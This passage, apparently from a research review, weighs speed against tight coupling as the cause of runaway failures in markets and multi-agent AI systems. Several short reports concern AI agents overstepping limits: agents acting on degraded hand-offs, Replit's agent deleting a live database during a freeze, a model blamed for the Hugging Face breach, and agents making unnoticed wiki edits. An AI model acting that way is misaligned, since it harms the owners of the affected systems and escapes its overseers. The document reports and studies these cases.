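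This failure had no reinforcing loop. Power Peg kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop, and its earlier trades did not speed it up. As with Robodebt, the total loss was the rate of loss times the correction delay. At a hundredth of the pace and with the same delay, Knight would have lost about $4.6 million, and probably less, because slower trading would have moved prices less. Knight could afford a loss of that size. It had absorbed one of nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks used test data to quote real prices. The 2012 loss left it with serious capital problems, and it merged with another trading firm the following July. So even if speed only multiplies a loss, it can determine whether a company survives a mistake.

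Critics can reply that the delay could have been shorter than 45 minutes. From 8:01 that morning, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The fault was detectable for almost an hour and a half before it caused any losses.

At the open, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that collected unmatched trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Their monitoring screen lagged in heavy trading, did not show the limits and gave no alarm. Knight also had no instructions about when to disconnect a faulty system, so technicians looked for the problem while SMARS kept trading. Like the crew at Three Mile Island, they misread the system and made the failure worse. At one point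 they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, and orders carrying the flag then switched on Power Peg there too.

The account had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have taken effect in about a second. The SEC concluded that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the episode. It also found that Knight had responded to earlier mistakes too narrowly, fixing the system that had failed without asking whether others could fail similarly. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

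The SEC wrote that, without appropriate controls, speed can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". That fits Knight, where people had time to act and wasted it. The case for speed as a cause in its own right is stronger when people have no time to act. Haldane (2011), in *The race to zero*, mentions a US trading firm that became insolvent in 16 seconds in 2003 after an employee accidentally switched on an algorithm. The firm took 47 minutes to realize it was insolvent. An automatic limit might have saved it, but no person could have made the correction in time, which is the main point of the speed explanation.

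### How competition for speed uses up slack

Andrew Haldane gave this speech as the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability. His main concern was how the race to trade faster changes the market everybody depends on.

Market makers are firms that offer both to buy and to sell the same share and earn the gap between the two prices, called the *spread*. The spread compensates them for the risk that the price will move against them. A firm that updates its prices faster faces less of this risk, so it can accept a smaller spread and take business from slower firms. By Haldane's figures, spreads on the largest UK shares, adjusted for how much prices were moving, fell by about 90% after 2004, as high-frequency trading grew.

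Haldane argued that the apparent slack from smaller spreads, which let people sell cheaply, disappears when it is needed. When prices swing, fast firms find each price harder to guess, so they widen their spreads or withdraw. Slower firms might once have bought then, but fast firms have taken much of their business. The slower firms that remain may not know the current price, as happened when data ran late in the Flash Crash.

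Heavy trading can hide a shortage of buyers. During 14 seconds of the Flash Crash, trading programs exchanged 27,000 E-mini contracts but bought only 200 more than they sold.

If speed causes tight coupling, critics cannot dismiss its role by saying that tight coupling was the real problem. Haldane, citing Perrow, thought that trading had become more complex and more tightly knit as firms raced to be faster. A firm that slows down alone loses business, so no single firm can restore slack. A reactor's designers can add slack with a larger water tank without changing the pace of the process. In a market, much of the slack consists of firms willing to buy, and competition for speed affects which firms remain.

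Critics can answer that the race for speed had a structural cause. Haldane traced it, and high-frequency trading itself, partly to rules that the European Union and the United States adopted in 2004 and 2005 to increase competition among exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange's share of trading in its own listed companies fell from about 80 percent in 2005 to 24 percent in early 2011. Once the same stock traded in many places, the fastest firm could profit from tiny price differences between them.

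The evidence that the race for speed made markets less stable is also thin. Haldane found that US share prices were more volatile and more correlated from 2005 to 2010 than from 1990 to 2004. But the later period includes the 2008 financial crisis, and he acknowledged that other factors might explain the pattern.

Exchanges might also restore slack without a speed limit by obliging market makers to keep buying in a crisis. Such duties are hard to write, and on 6 May 2010 some firms met theirs by offering to buy Accenture at one cent and to sell Sotheby's at $99,999.99. Haldane therefore also discussed a minimum time that an order must stand before it can be cancelled, which he expected to make trading more expensive on ordinary days but more dependable in a crisis.

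The reply about rules explains why firms wanted to be fast, but it doesn't remove the effect on slower firms. That effect depends on relative speed. If all firms were equally fast, whatever their speed, none would lose business for being slow.

### Price jumps too short for people to see

Johnson and colleagues base their claim of a new kind of behavior on price jumps that begin and end before a trader could react. In an early version of the work, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012), they counted a fall if a share's price dropped at least ten times before rising and lost more than 0.8 percent in under 1.5 seconds. They defined upward jumps the same way in reverse. They found 18,520 jumps of both kinds in US shares between 2006 and 2011, some lasting only 25 milliseconds. Such jumps remained common, at about a dozen a day, according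 to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*.

Johnson and colleagues examined the distribution of jump sizes to see whether the shortest jumps were a different kind of event. Jumps that lasted over a second fitted a power law, a common market pattern in which larger moves become rarer at a steady proportional rate. The fit broke down once they included jumps as short as about 650 milliseconds for falls and 950 for rises. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realize that her king is in checkmate, and most people need about a second to notice a signal and respond. They concluded that below these times the market enters an "all-machine phase".

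The paper's theory is that crowding makes this phase unstable. Traders in its model all watch the last m price moves, each up or down, and choose among strategies for responding. There are 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. With 1,000 traders and ten past moves, there are 2,048 strategies, so few traders share one. Fast programs have to be simple and use fewer past moves. With five, there are only 64 strategies, and about 16 traders crowd into each. By the paper's formulas, typical price swings are at least three times as large with five past moves as with ten.

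The theory therefore treats similar reactions as the main cause, as the critics would. Speed matters because it leaves programs less time to consider information, which makes them act more alike. Johnson gave the same explanation in the University of Miami press release *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), where he called fast algorithms "more likely to start adopting the same behavior". The researchers' proposed remedies also leave trading speed unchanged. In their model, adding traders with random strategies shrinks the jumps by up to about 30 percent, and adding traders who do the opposite of the crowd shrinks them about tenfold.

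But if fast programs must be simple, speed does cause the crowding. Better computers may weaken that premise, because they can process more information in the same millisecond.

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, attribute these crashes to market rules instead. They studied 5,140 price jumps from four volatile months in 2008 and 2010. US rules require traders to honor the best price displayed at each exchange, but not the second-best or later prices. A trader can use an *intermarket sweep order* to take the best price everywhere and send the rest of the order to one exchange. The rest then trades there at worse and worse prices, even if better ones remain elsewhere. On 7 October 2008, 58 trades took Goldman Sachs shares down 1.6 percent in less than 400 milliseconds, and 57 of them were labeled as sweep orders. The price returned to its earlier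 level at once.

Golub and colleagues classified 68 percent of the jumps as starting with sweep orders and 5 percent as starting when an exchange passed part of an order to another exchange. They could not classify the remaining 27 percent. Johnson and colleagues had argued against a cause in market rules because upward and downward jumps were about equally common. That argument excludes only rules that affect falling prices alone. A large buy order can push a price up in the same way that a large sell order can push it down, and 2,760 of the 5,140 jumps were upward.

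*Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) compared the two explanations using 5,529 jumps in large US shares in 2007 and 2008. In about 60 percent of them, a single order moved the best available price by at least half a percent. A person can place a single large order, so these jumps do not require programs reacting to one another. Goldman Sachs had 124 jumps in 2008 and Apple had nine. Apple's waiting orders were densely packed, while Goldman's had gaps that a price could fall through. However, the data recorded times only to the second, which is coarse for events this short.

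In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) found 526 price jumps in 100 heavily traded shares in 2014, using data to the millisecond, and 1,461 in 2021, using data to the nanosecond. Most came just after regular trading opened or closed, when fewer orders are waiting. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before a jump began, and the largest moves often involved little trading. They attribute the jumps to a shortage of orders, not to programs reacting to one another, and argue that it does not matter whether the traders are people or machines.

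The second part of that conclusion goes further than the evidence, because Henrichs and colleagues could not see who was trading or the full list of waiting orders. The rise in jumps from 2014 to 2021 is also not good evidence that faster machines made them more common. On one day in January 2021, American Airlines stock alone had 444 jumps while investors who had bet against certain companies rushed to buy back those companies' shares.

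The slowing test shows that speed does not cause a jump when one large order meets a gap in the waiting orders, because the price falls just as far if the exchange takes ten seconds to process the order. The exchange's speed only makes the jump too brief for people to see. In at least 40 percent of the jumps that Braun and colleagues studied, a single order moved the price enough to qualify as a jump.

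The case that speed is itself a cause is stronger when waiting orders are cancelled before anyone can trade against them. In 38 percent of the jumps that Golub and colleagues studied, traders had cancelled the best offers faster than the public price feed could report the change. Golub and colleagues also thought that high-frequency traders were probably behind most jumps, since ordinary investors cannot send sweep orders. Still, this evidence can be explained without a new kind of machine behavior, and these researchers have not had the data needed to test for one, which would show every order and its owner.

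### When a quick exit gives others a reason to run

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, make the most general argument that speed changes how a system behaves, not just how fast it moves. They start from an ordinary bank run, in which investors must decide whether to stay or run. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run exceeds θ, which is higher for a sturdier financial system. Staying always costs c, but brings in b only if there is no crisis. Running has a payoff of zero.

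Nobody knows θ exactly. Each investor sees a slightly inaccurate signal of it and has to guess what the others will do. An investor on the borderline, with no reason to expect many runners or few, treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance that the system survives is then θ, and staying is worthwhile if θ × b is greater than c. The threshold is

θ* = c/b

and a system weaker than θ* suffers a run. If staying costs half of what it can bring in, any system that cannot survive the loss of half its investors is at risk.

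Danielsson and Uthemann then add three advantages of AI, one at a time:

| Advantage of AI | Change in the model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better analysis | Each investor's own signal becomes more accurate | The threshold stays at c/b, but investors act more nearly as one |
| Common data | Investors give more weight to a signal they all see | If the common signal is accurate enough, the same system may or may not suffer a run, depending on what investors expect |
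| Speed | AI investors who run always get out, while people succeed only with probability p | The threshold rises as AI investors become more common |

With μ for the share of investors that are AI, the formula for speed is

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

The expression in square brackets is the largest share of investors who can get out. Suppose c/b is 0.5 and people who run get out 60 percent of the time. The threshold is 0.3 with no AI investors, 0.4 when half are AI, and 0.5 when all are. A system that could survive the loss of 35 percent of its investors was safe before AI and is unsafe once half the investors use it. This supports the speed explanation better than anything in the Knight case, because a quick exit for some investors can create a crisis that would not otherwise have happened.

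Critics can point out that speed has no effect on its own here. Running makes sense only because those who stay lose out in a crisis, and a crisis happens only if enough others leave. Danielsson and Uthemann agree that AI acts on old weaknesses, which they list as too much borrowing, a rush for cash under stress, and markets in which nobody can see others' risks. Less borrowing would raise θ and protect the system at any speed.

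The model introduces each advantage separately, so it can show the direction of each one's effect, but not which matters most, because Danielsson and Uthemann did not fit it to data. The formula for speed also leaves out the common signal, so it does not describe what happens when programs are both fast and alike.

The model also cannot separate speed from other ways of getting out reliably, because it does not represent how long anything takes. It classes investors as AI or human by whether they can reliably get out, so a slow investor with a guaranteed buyer counts as AI. An investor who runs also gets the same payoff whether they leave first or last. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that the first to sell get better prices and that AI will compress crises from days or weeks into minutes or hours. Both claims are plausible, but they come from the discussion around the model, not from its equations.

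The slowing test is also inconclusive in this model. If regulators slowed the machines, AI investors would get out less reliably, which would lower the threshold. Human investors would face less competition to get out and might do so more reliably, which would raise it. The net effect depends on how p changes, and the model takes p as given.

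## Do systems of AI agents have the features that the critics blame?

Researchers began applying Perrow's theory to AI when most AI systems still did one narrow job each. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many of these systems already met Perrow's criteria because even their makers could not fully explain their decisions, and because systems used in trading, cyberspace and warfare reacted to one another with little slack. Like Perrow, Maas counted speed as part of tight coupling. Maas made an exception for uses such as criminal sentencing, where courts act on a program's output slowly enough for people to catch mistakes.

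*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) is a practical guide that combines Perrow's theory with research on high reliability organizations. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) disagreed with Maas about coupling. They judged the AI of their day complex but not tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another, though they expected such systems to become more common. They added two features to Perrow's framework. *Availability* means that anyone can obtain a model, while few can build a reactor, so failures can start in many more places. *Incompleteness* means that a model works only up to some level of accuracy and may do worse on unfamiliar data.

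Bianchi and colleagues argued that, at the same error rate, a faster model makes more errors in a given time. To reduce coupling in a self-driving car linked to a language model, they suggested a screen asking the user to confirm each operation. Like a trading halt, this screen would both slow the system and cut a link between its parts.

Since then, people have connected the models. An AI *agent* is a language model inside software that lets it plan a step, carry it out with tools such as a database or web browser, observe the result and repeat. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes agents that increasingly deal with other organizations' agents. A company that can halt its own agents may have no way to halt a supplier's. Agents also carry out their own decisions, which removes much of the human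 delay that Maas had counted as a safeguard.

### What gets lost between agents

Agents usually hand work to one another in ordinary language, as summaries, plans or notes. A summary can mention a problem and still lose the instruction that went with it. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewing agent finds a security approval missing, so nobody may send a document to a vendor. The hand-off describes the missing approval as a formality, and the next agent sends the document.

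Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 trials on six model configurations. The reviewer had correctly identified the obstacle in every trial, and only the hand-off varied.

| Hand-off | Obstacle lost its force | Next agent chose a forbidden action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original finding, unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Finding absorbed into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated framing as low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
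| Obstacle left for someone else to resolve | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compression through several summaries | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The researchers also replayed 64 hand-offs, nearly all of them damaged. Restoring the full description of the obstacle cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2 percent to zero. Telling the next agent to check for authorization cut it to 1.6 percent but left the hand-offs as damaged as before. Anyone who looked only at the outcome would have missed that damage, which is the kind of hidden condition Perrow had in mind. The tasks were artificial, though, and the acting agent had instructions to trust the hand-off and not to treat a mere caveat as an obstacle, which probably raised the failure rates.

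Other failures occur only when agents are combined. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves this mathematically, defining an unsafe agent as one that ever requests a program from a list of dangerous ones. The paper constructs two numbered families of agents that never do so alone, whatever their input. A pair with one agent from each family is unsafe exactly when their numbers match. Testing agents one at a time therefore cannot establish that a team is safe. The proof does not show how common such pairs are.

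*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) reports a more ordinary case, in which a Claude model gave a claim a probability of 84 percent and a Llama model gave its opposite 89 percent. A program that accepted both as fair odds would pay $1.73 for a pair of bets certain to return $1. This was the worst of 1,876 groups of related questions.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents that each served a different person with a single coordinating agent that served everyone. In one of its four settings, between four and sixteen researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64 percent. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 percent. Each agent had a reasonable request, but none took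 charge of deciding which jobs mattered most. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent.

The teams failed because of how their agents interacted, as the critics would expect, but they stalled instead of running away. Interactive complexity can therefore make a group of agents fail without making the failure grow.

### How far an error travels

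Agents are tightly coupled when one agent's output becomes another's input with no test in between. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured what happens to errors in such a chain. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor saw the proposal and answered the question, and a critic reviewed the result. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google filled the roles in eight arrangements. Planners were wrong on 0.8 to 40.5 percent of questions, depending on the model and the test.

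Barrak reports that later stages corrected 1.3 to 10 percent of answers and changed 0.25 to 1.9 percent from right to wrong. These rates appear to be shares of all the exam questions in the study, including those the planner had answered correctly, so they would understate how often a later stage caught a mistake. That reading gives the average final accuracy on those questions, 89.2 percent. The table converts the rates into counts for 2,104 trials (263 exam questions in each of the eight arrangements).

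| Stage | Wrong answers received | Repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Wrong answers passed on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | none | none | none | 377 |
| Executor | 377 | 101 | 11 | 287 |
| Critic | 287 | 78 | 19 | 228 |

Each later stage caught only about 27 percent of the errors that reached it, but the chain did not amplify errors. It ended with 40 percent fewer than the planner had made.

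Errors can spread further in longer tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the original fault and found that the first visible symptom appeared a median of five recorded steps later. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. In 26 runs a second, independent fault also contributed, much as separate small failures combined at Three Mile Island. In one group of runs, fabricated facts surfaced after a median of five steps and misread observations after 8.5. The sample contains only failed runs, so it cannot show how many errors agents caught in time.

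Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted errors deliberately. They ran the same task with and without a planted error and compared what each agent received and produced. Some agents adopted the error, while others revised or rejected it. From these responses the researchers estimated W, a table of numbers showing how strongly a change in one agent's output reappears in the output of the agents that read it. If L is the longest chain of hand-offs, the accumulated effect is

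1 + W + W² + … + W^L

The branching ratio produces the same kind of sum, but the sum here stops after L hand-offs, so an error in a fixed workflow cannot grow without limit even if every hand-off enlarges it. Predictions built this way ranked different setups by vulnerability well, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A direct statistical prediction that left out the individual agents scored 0.47.

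Agents that keep rereading their own conversation have no such natural end. In the chain that *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models, each agent receives everything earlier agents wrote, which lets it improve on their work but also carries their mistakes forward. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) studies how a single false statement can spread as agents reuse it. It defines a false consensus as one in which the share of agents that accept the statement rises above a threshold and stays there for several rounds. Such a consensus is the closest that agents come to the reinforcing feedback in the critics' account. Like an overloaded server that stays down, the group can remain wrong after the original mistake no longer matters.

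### Different models, the same mistakes

People often add a second model to catch the errors of the first, which works only if the two make different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models and the other 349. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

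| Collection | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 71 models, 14,042 questions | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models, 12,032 questions | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed somewhat more, but the mistakes of more accurate models were also more alike, even across companies. If that continues, better models will make fewer errors, but those errors will be harder for another model to catch. In the same study, models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because the judge and the model it judged often gave the same wrong answer.

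*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. If 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

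Some of the agreement may come from a tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key, and models that agree on an exam question may not act together. Kim and colleagues therefore also simulated a labor market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had chosen independently. Similar models can thus repeat the same bad judgment without exchanging messages. The effect depends on the task, however. In Kohli's simulation, trading agents' selling barely changed when clients spread across ten AI providers.

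### The missing experiment on pace

Speed plays almost no part in these results, mainly because little in the tasks depends on time. A wrong plan for an exam question leads to the same wrong answer whether the executor replies in a second or a week, since nothing outside gets worse in the meantime and nobody is on the way to intervene. The slowing test would favor the structure explanation here, but only because the tasks are designed in a way that keeps speed from affecting the results. For the same reason, the fact that the formula of Yu and colleagues omits time is not evidence that speed is harmless.

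Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, show how pace could enter. They divide an agent's work into units, such as one cycle of editing and testing code. If each unit is correct with probability p, given that the earlier ones were, then L units are all correct with probability p^L. To keep this at or above a target τ, checks can be at most

L* = ln τ / ln p

units apart, rounded down. With p at 0.95 and a target of one half, L* is 13. The formula counts work and ignores hours, but human reviewers work by the clock. If a unit takes ten minutes, a reviewer must check about every two hours, and if it takes ten seconds, about every two minutes.

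Applied to an agent that works until a reviewer arrives, the same arithmetic gives:

| Time per unit | Reviewer arrives after | Error rate per unit | Units completed | Chance that all are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 10 minutes | 5% | 60 | 5% |
| 100 seconds | 10 minutes | 5% | 6 | 74% |
| 100 seconds | 100 minutes | 5% | 60 | 5% |
| 10 seconds | 1 minute | 5% | 6 | 74% |
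| 10 seconds | 10 minutes | 0.5% | 60 | 74% |

As with the two pricing programs, slowing an agent helps only if correction does not slow down too. Cutting the error rate tenfold helps about as much as slowing the agent tenfold. But the table is based on the assumption that the error rate stays the same however fast the agents work and however they are linked. An experiment would need to test this assumption.

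An experiment to separate the effects of speed and structure would have to vary the agents' pace, the reviewer's delay and the links between agents independently. It would need a setting that changes on its own, such as a filling warehouse or a live database, so that late corrections have consequences. Researchers would also have to measure the damage done before correction as well as the final answer. They should slow the agents by adding waiting time without letting the models compute for longer, because a model that reasons for longer may also make fewer mistakes. The results would support the structure explanation if an added check prevented the damage at every pace, and the speed explanation if the check worked only below a certain pace.

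Paliskara and colleagues came close to testing the effect of speed in a setting where four agents had to get software fixes tested and merged before a release deadline. The three versions differed in both how long the tests took and how many machines ran them, and the researchers did not vary the agents' own pace.

A fast pace may also result from failure. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, summarizes a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents involving cockpit automation. Links between automated systems spread failures that would otherwise have stayed isolated, and complexity could hide that a backup shared a weakness with the system it protected. Malfunctions could also speed up events, leaving pilots less time to diagnose the problem. An experiment that fixed the pace in advance would miss this effect.

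### Evidence that agents can recover

Many teams of agents are loosely coupled by most of Perrow's criteria. Software work can usually wait, another model can take over, and developers can often restore an earlier version. The exceptions are actions that nobody can undo. Li and colleagues cite Replit's coding agent, which deleted a live database while changes were forbidden.

Checks between agents can also work well. Barrak compared simple chains of agents with chains that used a fixed hand-off format and validated each stage's output. With Claude in all three roles, the change raised accuracy on programming questions from 61.4 to 97.6 percent but left its accuracy on logic questions unchanged. Yu and colleagues found that giving the most vulnerable agent retrieved documents raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and increased the amount of text processed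 by 16 percent.

Separate agents can outperform a central one. Paliskara and colleagues simulated a fully booked clinic where agents for urgent patients had to displace routine appointments and rebook them. Teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded in 70.5 percent of cases. The researchers then told every agent not to offer substitutes for a same-day visit, to act on information from relatives and to book before ending a call. Success rose to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for a central coordinator.

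Preventing agents from messaging one another had opposite effects in two of the settings. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better without messages, scoring 81.0 percent rather than 69.5 percent, perhaps because they still shared patient notes. With the shared computing budget, removing messages cut the Opus 5 teams' result from 30 percent to 7 percent of the best possible value. Links between markets also both helped and harmed in the Flash Crash.

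Some safety researchers doubt that Perrow's emphasis suits AI. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that people inside the organizations knew about the hazards behind disasters such as *Challenger* and Bhopal but did not act on them, which is close to Hopkins's objection. The experiments on agents partly support this argument. In the trials of Sun and colleagues, the reviewer always knew about the obstacle. In the clinic experiment, information about some patients arrived over several calls. When an Opus 5 team failed to book one of these patients in time, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end in 80 percent of cases. These failures look more like Robodebt's unread legal advice than like an unforeseeable interaction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts Perrow's theory as a starting point, but requires anyone applying it to an AI deployment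 to explain the interactions involved.

Documented large accidents involving AI agents are scarce. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) had to base *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* on published examples and invented scenarios about a power grid and a welfare system. In July 2026, OpenAI attributed a breach at the AI company Hugging Face to one of its own models, and Hugging Face's chief executive called the incident "possibly the first of its kind" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The scarcity may mean that agents are loosely coupled enough to recover, or that companies have not yet given them access to much they could damage. Poor detection could also keep the count low. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a public programming wiki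 in May and June, and nobody noticed until late August.

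## Which features should interventions target?

An intervention can slow a runaway loop, weaken it, give the system more slack, make its actors respond differently or speed up correction. Real measures usually do several of these at once. The five-second halt in the E-mini, for example, both stopped sales and gave buyers time to arrive. In theory, though, one can change a single quantity at a time.

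### One loop, five levers

Consider a Hawkes loop in which each event triggers 1.2 others on average, reactions fade at a rate of 1 per minute, and somebody can shut the loop off after ten minutes. With n for the branching ratio, b for the pace and T for the correction delay,

growth before shutdown = exp((n − 1) × b × T)

which here is exp(2), or 7.4-fold.

| Change | Branching ratio | Activity at shutdown, relative to the start |
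| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| Halve the pace | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Halve the correction delay | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Cut one link in ten | 1.08 | 2.2 |
| Cut one link in five | 0.96 | 0.7 |

Halving the pace has the same effect as halving the delay because the formula multiplies the two. An exchange that cannot slow traders to half their pace can get the same result by halting them in half the time.

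Cutting links works so well here because growth depends on how far n exceeds 1, and the excess is only 0.2. Cutting one link in twelve halves the excess, and cutting one in six removes it. Cutting one in five keeps the loop from running away, however fast it runs. But each trigger still leads to 25 events, and a burst takes about 25 minutes to fade to 37 percent, so a server with little spare capacity could still collapse.

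The ranking reverses when n is above about 1.67, where halving the loop's pace reduces growth more than cutting a fifth of its links. If n is 3, activity grows 485 million-fold in ten minutes. Cutting a fifth of the links reduces that to 1.2 million-fold, while halving the pace reduces it to 22,000-fold. Neither change would prevent runaway failure in a real system with an n of 3, which needs a much deeper cut or an automatic stop.

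Operators also rarely know n well enough to tell how many links to cut. Estimates for the E-mini, the best-studied market, have ranged from 0.3 to 1, so cutting a fifth of the links may leave a loop just below the threshold or just above it. Halving the pace or the delay reduces the damage from any growing loop, whatever its n. This is a practical reason to target pace and delay, even for someone who thinks the structure is to blame.

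Slack determines how much growth a system can survive. Suppose something breaks when activity reaches five times its starting level. In this loop that takes eight minutes, but the shutdown takes ten. If the system could bear ten times the starting level, it would last 11.5 minutes and survive. Each doubling of the limit adds 3.5 minutes, however high the limit already is. Slack helps more against a steady loss, like the leak at Three Mile Island, where doubling the reserve doubles the time until it runs out.

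Making actors less alike can also lower n. If a fifth of the traders who sell after every fall switched to a rule that ignores falls, n would drop to 0.96, as it would if someone cut their links. In a failure like CrowdStrike's, where n was zero, making machines less alike instead reduces the number that fail together.

### Slowing the traders

Speed bumps and batch auctions are the best-known ways to slow trading, but their designers mainly wanted to end a costly race among firms to trade fastest. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) compared the prices of the E-mini and SPY, which track the same index. When one moved, orders waiting in the other briefly had out-of-date prices, and the fastest trader could profit from them. These gaps typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit per gap hardly changed, so firms were paying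 for faster connections just to keep their chance of earning it.

In a *batch auction*, the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then matches them all at one price. If auctions run every tenth of a second, a trader who is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than others benefits only from news that arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second before an auction, or about one time in a thousand. Firms then have to compete on price. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders every five seconds until March 2020, so a whole market can work this way.

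A *speed bump* delays orders instead. The US exchange IEX sends them through 38 miles of coiled cable, which takes 350 millionths of a second. During the delay, the exchange updates certain orders whose prices follow the wider market, so a fast trader cannot trade against them at an old price.

Races between high-frequency traders raise investors' costs. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used London Stock Exchange records that included failed attempts to trade. They found about one race a minute in each FTSE 100 share. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about a fifth of trading volume. They estimated that ending the races would lower investors' cost of liquidity by 17 percent.

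Neither batch auctions nor IEX's 350-microsecond delay would have slowed most of the Flash Crash. The E-mini fell for 808 seconds, long enough for about 8,000 auctions at ten a second. For a program that takes a second to react to a price, the delay makes each round 0.035 percent longer. Batch auctions might have helped in the final half-second, when participants sold 1,100 contracts. There would have been five auctions, each setting one price, and programs would have had a tenth of a second to bid before each one, if any were still willing to buy.

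The delay matters more between the fastest programs. Two programs that respond to each other in 50 millionths of a second would take 400 millionths with IEX's speed bump, eight times as long. But a delay on one US exchange doesn't slow the others, and it can make trading on them worse. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began to delay most orders that accept an existing offer, while exempting many of the orders that make offers. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that the firms making offers on Alpha gained, while trading became more expensive across the market.

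The better argument that these measures protect against crashes comes from Haldane's point that the race drives out slower firms. If a speed bump kept more of those firms in the market, more buyers might be there when prices fell. This added slack would be hard to measure because it would only appear in a crisis.

### Selling more slowly

The autumn 2022 sell-off in UK government bonds, or gilts, is better evidence that pace matters, although it took weeks rather than microseconds. Many pension funds held gilts through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy more gilts than their clients' money alone would cover. When gilt prices fell sharply, the LDI funds had to sell gilts to reduce their borrowing, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England intervened by buying gilts.

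In spring 2026, after war broke out in the Middle East, hedge funds sold about twice as many gilts as pension funds and insurers had sold before the Bank of England intervened in 2022, but the market stayed orderly. The Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributes the difference to pace, since the 2022 sales fell within a week and the 2026 sales were spread over a month. The 2022 sellers were therefore about twice as fast in cash terms, and more than three times as fast in terms of interest rate risk because they sold longer-dated bonds.

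Other things had changed too. Some hedge funds bought gilts in March and April 2026 while others sold. The Bank of England also credits the resilience that LDI funds have built since 2022. UK regulators now expect these funds to withstand a rise of at least 2.5 percentage points in gilt yields, so they have less need to sell when prices drop. This slack also weakens the feedback loop, because a fund that can absorb a fall in prices does not add to it. The episode supports slower selling, but structure may also explain part of the result.

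Selling more slowly reduced the damage in Kohli's simulation, but it exposes the seller to the risk that prices will keep falling. A single adviser has little reason to do it while others sell at once, so somebody usually has to impose it on all of them.

### Pauses that traders can see coming

A *circuit breaker* stops trading when prices move by a set amount. China introduced one for its whole share market on 4 January 2016. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300 index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move would close the market for the day.

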